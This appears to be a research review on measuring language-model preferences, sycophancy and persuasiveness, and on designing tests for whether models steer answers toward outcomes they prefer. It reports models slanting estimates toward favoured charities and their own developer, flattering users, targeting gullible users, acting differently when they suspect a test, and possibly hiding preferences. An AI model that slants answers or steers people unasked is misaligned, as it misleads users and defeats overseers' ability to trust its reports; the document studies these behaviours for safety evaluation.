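Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between states of the world such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question repeatedly and in both orders, which gave a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing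 x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the three outcomes are a clinic staying open, the village hall getting a new roof and the council repainting a bus shelter. If their average utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and the square root is 1 for every pair, the formula gives the percentages in the middle column. The last column describes a model that makes the same choices in the first two comparisons but usually picks the shelter over the clinic.

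| | Consistent model | Cyclical model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses clinic over roof | 84% | 84% |
| Chooses roof over shelter | 84% | 84% |
| Chooses clinic over shelter | 98% | 30% |
| Chance that one choice from each pair forms a cycle | 4% | 50% |

Researchers score consistency in two ways. They can fit utilities to some pairs and check whether these predict the model's choices in the others. If a model picks the clinic over the roof and the roof over the shelter, the utilities predict that it will pick the clinic over the shelter. A consistent model does so, while a cyclical one picks the shelter. Researchers can also calculate how often three choices form a cycle like this.

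A model that chose by coin toss would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. A model with weak preferences that fit the formula perfectly, choosing at rates of 55, 55 and 60 per cent, would produce them 24 per cent of the time. A low cycle score therefore requires decisive choices as well as consistent ones.

### Consistency and capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 outcomes. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were more decisive, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. Preference cycles also became rarer as scores rose, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent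 of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the work, the newer models again valued the lives of atheists and Muslims well above those of Christians.

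The rise with capability is less certain. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after that outcome is improved. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A set of seven passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

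| Share of sets that passed | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, and letting a model reason first made more difference than moving from Mini to the full model. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole set. Their result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' trend, since consistency could rise steeply between the small models of 2023 and GPT-4o and then level off.

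### Wording, order and setting

If a preference depends on how the researcher words the question, it is a poor guide to what the model will do in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked their questions in seven languages, varied the phrasing and option labels, added typing errors, and placed the questions in the middle of long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

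The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, and the resulting utilities predict held-out choices better. Their interpretation is reasonable for close pairs, but a model that didn't understand the question might also answer "A" every time, and averaging would record that as indifference too.

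In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object to forced choices more generally, because such choices mix a model's preferences with other influences on its answer.

Changing the task affects stated preferences more than changing the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Their broad ranking of 50 outcomes, such as which categories came above others, usually stayed the same when the task changed. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a related test on countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to the task. A researcher who wants to use a model's preferences to predict its forecasts should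 therefore elicit them in a forecasting setting, and rely more on the order of the outcomes than on the distances between them.

### Consistency learned from text

A model could also rank outcomes consistently because the people who wrote its training text did. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, and suspect that overlapping training text causes this. They argue that utilities have much more structure than a simple bias and can guide decisions, wherever they came from.

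For an answerer, the reply is half right. A forecast slanted by a preference the model absorbed from the internet misleads readers as much as any other slanted forecast. But consistent rankings alone don't show that a model cares about what it ranks. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that models told to rank names alphabetically gave almost perfectly consistent rankings. The risk depends on whether a ranking predicts which way a model's answers lean when the answers have consequences.

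### From preferences to advice and effort

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they then asked the models which recipient a user should give to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low. This answers the objection that forced choices would not carry over to advice, at least for donations.

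However, the advice question nearly repeated the preference question, since it offered the same pairs and described the decision to the model as subjective. Two ways of measuring preferences, by pairs and by a full ranking of 36 recipients, correlated at only 0.91 to 0.92. The advice question also had no correct answer from which the advice could depart.

Slama and colleagues gave models reading questions and told them that each correct answer would earn money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one showed signs of being less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On harder tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, though the test could have missed a small one.

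Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect their writing. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models then compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake. Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When models were simply urged to try hard, their pieces won 76.8 per cent of comparisons and improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work.

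A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that a single essay has little bearing on whether anyone lives or dies. The author agreed that it is hard to make such stakes realistic without hinting at the behaviour the researcher is looking for. The stakes did matter in one condition. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when no outcome was mentioned. But the researchers chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this is not evidence that each model's own ranking guides its work.

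A lack of extra effort also does not show that an AI's preferences leave its answers unaffected, because moving a forecast from 50 to 53 per cent does not take the skill and work that improving an essay does.

### Estimates that lean

The best evidence that answers lean toward a model's preferences comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). Models were asked to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other runs swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time.

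Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning had described 48 million as its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed.

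Some of the lean may come from a tendency to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to win. Betley and colleagues tested this with a bet that decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity. The Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly.

The researchers also asked the models to forecast the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower chances when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than in another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

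These results count against the persistence claim, because some current answerers already slant answers towards certain outcomes. They provide less evidence about growth. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 were less biased than their predecessors, and Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

For the giraffe and bubble questions, the researchers inferred the models' preferences from the lean in their answers. They measured preferences separately in only one test. Models scored 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then in new conversations had to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock to make its choice random, and to 0.14 when it could toss a coin.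 With the clock, the model often read the time before deciding how the time would determine its choice.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the link between stated preferences and answers, because the model's instructions called for an even split and its picks departed from it in the direction of its stated preferences. However, the scores may partly reflect what the model thought would be good for the friends, and the model was making random picks rather than forecasts. None of the studies described here first measured preferences and then checked whether they predicted the direction of error in forecasts or estimates.

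### A test of the link

The researcher can run that check by combining two of these designs. In one set of conversations, she measures the model's preferences among Slama and colleagues' recipients. In new conversations, she runs Betley and colleagues' bet, replacing the good cause with one of the recipients and the bad cause with the same middling recipient every time. She keeps the conversations separate because a model that has just ranked the recipients might slant its estimates simply to stay consistent with its ranking.

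For each recipient, she runs the bet equally often in both directions. The lean is the share of estimates that favour the recipient, minus 50 points. She then correlates lean with utility across all recipients.

Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation. If the true correlation is r, the expected result is about

r × √(reliability of the utilities × reliability of the leans)

where reliability is the share of the differences between recipients that is real and not noise. Suppose r is 0.6, the utilities have a reliability of 0.9, and the true leans have a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 estimates per recipient, the leans have a reliability of about 0.5 and the expected correlation is 0.40. She needs 47 recipients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or about 1,200 estimates in all. With 225 estimates per recipient, the reliability rises to 0.9 and 25 recipients are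 enough, but the total is over 5,600. It is cheaper to test many recipients a few times each.

She should also report how large the leans are. One of Slama and colleagues' models had a correlation of 0.64 between its preferences and its accuracy on the reading questions, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. She could measure the size in points of lean per standard deviation of utility. Using raw utilities would make comparisons between models misleading, because a more decisive model has more widely spread utilities, which makes the same leans look smaller.

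A correlation near zero does not rule out a consequence preference, because the model may be waiting for a better chance to act on it or may have misreported its preferences in the first set of conversations.

### Repeating the test during training

A developer can repeat the test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The link between utilities and leans should strengthen steadily if the gradual claim is right, and appear suddenly if the abrupt version is. Checkpoints are better for this than successive products because fewer things change from one to the next. For example, Kimi K2.6 may have leaned less than its predecessor because of its size, its training text or a deliberate correction, and an outsider can't tell which. Slama and colleagues leave it to future work to study how scale affects such behaviour and where in training it emerges.

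The measured correlation can rise during training even if the link does not change. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 throughout and the leans have a reliability of 0.5, but the reliability of the utilities grows from 0.3 to 0.9 as the model's choices become more consistent. The measured correlation then rises from 0.23 to 0.40. To correct for this, the developer can split each checkpoint's answers in half, estimate the reliabilities from how well the halves agree, and divide the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction is unstable when the choices are close to random, so at those checkpoints the developer would do better to report that the model has no measurable preferences yet.

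Tracking the link also takes more outcomes than detecting it once. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 at one checkpoint from 0.5 at another requires about 134 recipients, nearly twice as many as Slama and colleagues used. The developer should also save checkpoints at short intervals around each change of training method. If the link grew steadily between the end of training on text and the end of training on users' ratings, it would look like a jump if checkpoints were saved only at those two points.

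## Trends in sycophancy and persuasiveness

Developers rarely publish their checkpoints, so outsiders mostly have to study how answerers change from one released model to the next. Researchers have measured two properties across many models. One is sycophancy, the tendency to move an answer towards what the user already thinks, and the other is persuasiveness, the ability to move the user towards the answer.

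Neither sycophancy nor persuasiveness amounts to influence-seeking. Sycophancy is a disposition that training may reward, but a model may agree with people out of a habit copied from its training text, without choosing its answers for their effect. Persuasiveness is an ability that a model may use only when a user asks it to argue for something.

### The early link with model size

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether language models repeat a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research, and found that larger models did so more often. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount that the large models already did this before being trained on human ratings, and that this training neither increased the tendency nor removed it. Wei and colleagues then found a similar rise with size in Google's PaLM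 models. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy in the untuned ones. Only later models tuned to follow instructions clearly agreed with users.

A steady rise in sycophancy with model size would fit the continuity view, since sycophancy is easy to measure and already does some harm. Later research has complicated this picture.

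### When training on ratings makes it worse

Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to score well with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a share p of answers agreed with the user's mistake before training, the share afterwards is

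p′ = pA / (pA + (1 − p)C)

where A is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and C is its average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises whenever A is larger than C.

Because the exponential weights the highest rewards so heavily, A can be larger than C even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a common mistake 30 per cent of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 3, so the average for agreeing is 0.3. With gentle training (β = 0.5), agreement falls to 26 per cent, but it rises to 31 per cent at β = 1 and 71 per cent at β = 2.

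A developer who had seen only the gentler training might conclude that training on ratings cures sycophancy. Here, training harder on the same ratings reverses the result, without any change in the model's capability. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it had done so only 1 per cent of the time, training at β = 2 would have raised this to about 5 per cent. Better knowledge should therefore protect a model on questions of fact, though perhaps not on matters of taste or opinion.

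Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

### How much people reward flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests whether human ratings favour flattery. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count. The researchers graded the answers in three datasets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

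The exceptions depended on who rated the answers. When a user made an unjustified moral claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose marking instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a copy trained with instructions that downplayed these values. The researchers had chosen the values because they were likely to make a judge reward flattery. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by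 7 points across 14 models. Giving an assistant memory of its users could therefore make it more sycophantic without any change to the model, and a benchmark without user profiles would not detect this.

### Where in training it appears

Some developers publish their models at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on three benchmarks. These measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the percentages for one of the models, OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters).

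| Benchmark | After training on text | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In all three models, the version trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as the version trained on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people's preferences teach models to flatter, is mostly wrong.

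Their figures also show a rise that this conclusion does not cover. OLMo's agreement with opinions increased by almost 12 points in the last stage of training, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check and gives no weight to anyone's approval. The other model with such a stage gained only 1.5 points, so the rise may be peculiar to OLMo, but it is a reason to keep measuring until training ends.

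Yao and colleagues distinguish deference, which is giving weight to a claim that comes with the question, from capitulation, which is dropping an answer already given because the user objects. Benchmarks tend to combine the two. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and found deference in every version that had been trained only on text. These versions gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from someone who is usually wrong. Capitulation to an objection with no reason or alternative answer was largely absent from them but present in every version with further training.

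They also separated how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its original answer. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the suggestion raises two models' odds on that answer tenfold. A model that had preferred the right answer by 20 to 1 keeps it, while one that had preferred it by 5 to 1 switches. A benchmark that counts switches would rate the second model as more sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally. Later training usually makes models more confident, so it can hide their susceptibility from such a benchmark.

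### No clear trend in released models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) directly compared models from different dates. They sent 60 standard opening messages, each from a user leaning one way on a decision, to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

The messages came from an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. The chatbot was sycophantic by several measures, and raised 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Even so, chatting with it left people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chat did. The chatbot's information apparently outweighed its flattery. A more flattering version reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat,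 and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. We can therefore infer little from a model's sycophancy alone about how far it distorts decisions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because researchers measure different things. Training OLMo to imitate example answers lowered its sycophancy by 18 points on one benchmark and raised it by 31 on another. Yang and colleagues found that models trained only on text often abandon correct answers, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly don't, perhaps because the challenges in Yang's study included arguments and citations.

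Sycophancy can also follow different trends across model size and release date. Suppose that a tenfold increase in model size adds five points of sycophancy, while each year's training improvements remove five. If models grow tenfold every year, successive releases will score the same, although the larger of two models trained the same way will still score higher. The 2022 result and the flat trend could then both be right.

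If the trend were flat because developers kept correcting the problem, it would be poor support for the persistence claim, since it would last only as long as the corrections did. It would be equally poor evidence that influence-seeking is absent, because standard sycophancy tests can miss it. In Williams and colleagues' therapy scenario, a model learned to target gullible users, but its score on those tests hardly changed.

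### What makes a model persuasive

Persuasiveness rises with model size, but how developers train and instruct a model can matter more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

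Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 points to its persuasive effect (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had tuned identically. Among models tuned by their developers it was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so computing power did not reliably predict their persuasiveness.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. On the overall trend, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to gain as much from size alone.

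The researchers also built a program to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and had it pick the one it rated highest from at least twelve. This raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them information about the individual user added less than half a point. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

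In a smaller experiment, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues' *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, but further training on which arguments had worked better added nothing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, imitation had added almost nothing. However, the settings differed greatly. Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts instead of conversations, and started from a model they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, so their method may not have been sensitive enough to detect ordinary persuasion.

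Researchers sometimes save money by using a model as the audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models persuade more, but the listener was always a small Llama model, so the study doesn't show whether people would react the same way.

### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI could out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people on ten British policy questions. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000 on top of their pay.

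| Persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis, so the two columns have different totals. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even with this coaching, no individual's estimated effect was larger than the AI's average.

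The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

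In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

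The researchers instructed every AI to persuade, so the experiments measure only how persuasive the models can be. The main results combine several models, so they do not show how persuasiveness changed from one generation to the next.

### If the danger begins at superhuman persuasion

On one version of the threshold view, an answerer becomes dangerous once it can out-persuade the people who use or check it. If the threshold is being more persuasive than expert humans in a text conversation, current models have already reached it. A supporter of this view must then say either that the danger is already here or that the threshold is higher.

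A supporter of the threshold view could reasonably place the threshold higher, because moving a stranger's opinion on a policy by a dozen points, most of which fades within a year, is much easier than persuading a trained auditor to approve an unsafe system. But the supporter should say how much higher, perhaps by specifying what share of auditors must change a correct verdict, or that an effect must last six months.

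The results also weaken the idea that ability changes suddenly at the human level. In the 2025 experiments, persuasiveness rose by a point or two per tenfold increase in computing power. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over the elite debaters (4.6 points) was only about a point larger than the debaters' lead over the public (3.6). The consequences could still change suddenly, because a campaign that replaces its canvassers with software can hold a million conversations in an evening.

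If AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, short answers are a safeguard, though only a partial one. An AI can't make 37 claims on a website that publishes only a single probability, and Armstrong's oracle, which can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", has even less room. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a future model might find arguments that work for reasons other than their number.

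### Which trends would favour each view

The trend relevant to the two views is whether models push people towards outcomes the models prefer when nobody has asked them to persuade, and whether later models push harder. The table assumes that models keep becoming more persuasive when asked.

| Unrequested persuasion towards preferred outcomes | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Rises steadily over several generations | A gradual, visible rise in risk |
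| Stays near zero | Persistence, or a threshold not yet reached |
| Stays near zero, then jumps | A threshold, if the training method did not change at the same time |

Both views are therefore compatible with models becoming more able to persuade while their unprompted persuasion stays flat. A steady rise in unprompted persuasion is easier to interpret, but it could occur without any change in disposition. Suppose one model moves people by 8 points when asked to persuade and by 1 point when not asked, and its successor moves them by 14 points and 1.75 points. Both use an eighth of their ability when not asked. The risk has grown because the ability has, so experimenters need to measure ability and unprompted persuasion together.

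Users are unlikely to notice such a rise. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. According to the gradual claim, danger grows visibly, but this rise would be visible only to someone measuring it.

### The missing measurement

The most useful measurement would track unprompted persuasion across several generations of models and score its direction. Two studies partly do this. In one, *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to persuade from an existing test and gave a 7-billion-parameter model a simulated user who doubted some claim. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 honest arguments for harmless claims. The rate at which it tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23 to 59 per cent, and the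 rate for clearly harmful claims rose from 0 to 4 per cent. Training a model to argue for harmless claims can therefore make it more likely to attempt persuasion on topics where nobody wanted it.

The study compared one model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show a trend across generations. It also counted only arguments in favour of the claim, so a model arguing hard against it would appear not to persuade at all. The original model argued for harmless true claims 91 per cent of the time, as a good answerer should when a user doubts a fact, so counting attempts doesn't distinguish informing people from steering them.

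*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63 per cent of human comments on the same Reddit questions. The list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful reply counts as persuasive. Because the rate is already 99.96 per cent, this measure also can't show whether later models use more persuasion.

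A better test would ask for advice on a choice and vary who benefits. Suppose the treasurer of a village club asks which of two accounting programs to buy, and says that only price and ease of use matter. The maker of one program gives part of its profits to a charity that the model ranks highly, and the maker of the other gives to one it ranks in the middle. The experimenter swaps the charities in half of the conversations, and the treasurer leans towards program A in half and program B in the other half. A grader scores the model's support for A from −100 to 100. The averages might be:

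| | Favourite charity gains from A | Favourite charity gains from B |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer leans towards A | 40 | 30 |
| Treasurer leans towards B | 10 | 0 |

The overall average of 20 reflects the merits of program A, along with any constant bias. Half the difference between the rows, 15 points, is sycophancy, and half the difference between the columns, 5 points, is persuasion towards the outcome the model prefers. A model could become less sycophantic and more inclined to steer at the same time, and a test that measured only agreement would record an improvement.

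The experimenter should test old and new models in the same weeks, with the same users and grader. She should also ask each model to argue openly for each program, to measure its ability to persuade. Scoring the text costs much less than measuring changes of mind. If people's changes of attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a one-point difference between two groups takes about 6,300 people in each group. She could therefore score every model's answers first and use human participants only for models whose answers favor one program.

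Betley and colleagues used a similar reversal in their charity bets, but they measured slanted estimates instead of persuasion. The known trends don't show whether answerers are becoming more inclined to steer people as they get better at it. Finding out would require a directional test on a series of similarly trained models.

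## Ruling out other explanations of a result

Suppose a directional test finds that new models favour the accounting program whose maker supports their favourite charity. The models may be seeking influence, but they may also have taken the mention of the charity as a hint, acted out a role from stories, reacted as they would to any talk of consequences, or correctly used information in the prompt. A finding of no shift also has rival explanations, and researchers need a separate check for each.

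### When the answers shift

A user who mentions that a high estimate will help a charity may seem to be asking for a high estimate. The prompt in Betley and colleagues' bets asked for the most accurate number, so a slanted estimate didn't follow the instructions, but the models may have been guessing at what the user secretly wanted. The slant was at or near its strongest when the only stake was whether the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, which a concern for good causes can't explain.

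One check is to ask for accuracy again, more bluntly. When the researchers added "Don't give a biased answer", the lean shrank in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but hardly changed in Opus 4.7. A lean that persists after such a request is hard to explain as obedience. If it disappears, the model may have been following a hint, or the request may have suppressed a real tendency.

A model may also be imitating a character. Its training text contains many stories in which a powerful AI quietly steers people, and a prompt about an AI whose forecasts decide an election may lead it to continue one. To check, the researcher can keep the mathematics of the roof appeal but remove anything that resembles such a story. For example, the model might forecast whether a jar of pebbles will be full by evening, knowing that its published forecast affects how many pebbles people add. She could also write the task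 in an invented language, as Krueger suggested for his unit test. If the shift appears only in the familiar version, and the model answers the unfamiliar version correctly when its answer can't affect the outcome, imitation is the likelier cause. A commenter on *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* suggested looking for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts, which a single role would not explain.

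The model may also be performing for the researchers. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were talking to real users, but the models still classified 15 to 55 per cent of the interactions as tests. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, so misbehaviour in these conditions looks more like an attempt to give researchers an interesting result. This argument is weak for models that rarely suspected a test, and the paper does not rule out scheming. A similar comparison can still be used to check forecasts. If a forecast shifts more when the prompt reads like a research paper than when it reads like a note from a village treasurer, the model may be trying to please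 researchers.

### Neutral text and known updates

Alarming text can change a model's answer regardless of what the text is about. Adding neutral text of the same length in the same place shows how much of the change comes from the extra text alone. Suppose a model's average forecast is 60 with a bare prompt, 63 when the prompt also describes a hall's opening hours, and 68 when it warns that the hall may close. The warning accounts for five of the eight points, and the other three come from the extra text.

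*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used this control on AI judges that inspect the work of AI agents. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of equal length, while a note claiming that the work had a particular fault had a far larger effect. Notes in the system prompt or at the end of the conversation had about twice the effect of notes in the middle, so the neutral text has to match the note in position as well as length.

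Neutral text can also move answers by itself. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels shifted the verdicts of several small judge models. A researcher needs all three versions, because without the bare prompt she can't tell how much the neutral text contributes.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how a judge's tastes pass to the models it scores, used a stricter control. Its paired prompts contain exactly the same words, but one judge likes sloths and dislikes lemurs, and the other has the opposite tastes. The same method works for consequences. One prompt could say that a high forecast will close the clinic and save the library, and the other that it will close the library and save the clinic. Both prompts are equally alarming, so alarm alone can't explain a difference between the answers.

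Sometimes a model is right to change its answer. When Betley and colleagues asked for the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst, some models took the question to be about the company in which the user planned to invest, so the company's name was relevant. The researchers therefore ran a second task, in which the user quoted a tweet critical of language models and asked for the chance that such models would lead to human-level AI at any company. The tweet tagged one company at the end, which should not affect the forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic's prospects when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

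In the roof appeal, a warning that the hall will close if the appeal fails might make donors more generous, so an honest forecaster should raise its estimate. To separate this from steering, the researcher can control how the simulated donors react to the warning. In one version, they respond to it and the fixed point rises from 60 to 70. In the other, they ignore it, the prompt says so, and the fixed point stays at 60. A model that answers 70 and 60 has updated correctly. If it answers 75 and 65 instead, it has added five points in both versions, and the researcher can then reverse the consequences to see whether the extra points come from a preference or from optimism.

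### When the answers do not shift

A clean result may only mean that the model didn't understand its influence or couldn't find a better-scoring answer. The comprehension questions test the first possibility, and the run in which the researcher tells the model to maximise its score tests the second.

A model may also produce a clean result because it has no preference between the outcomes in the test. Betley and colleagues note that GPT models may have leaned less than Claude models because they have weaker preferences about good causes or their own developer, not because they keep their preferences out of their answers. A clean result in a consequence test is therefore stronger evidence when the researcher has first measured a clear preference between the outcomes.

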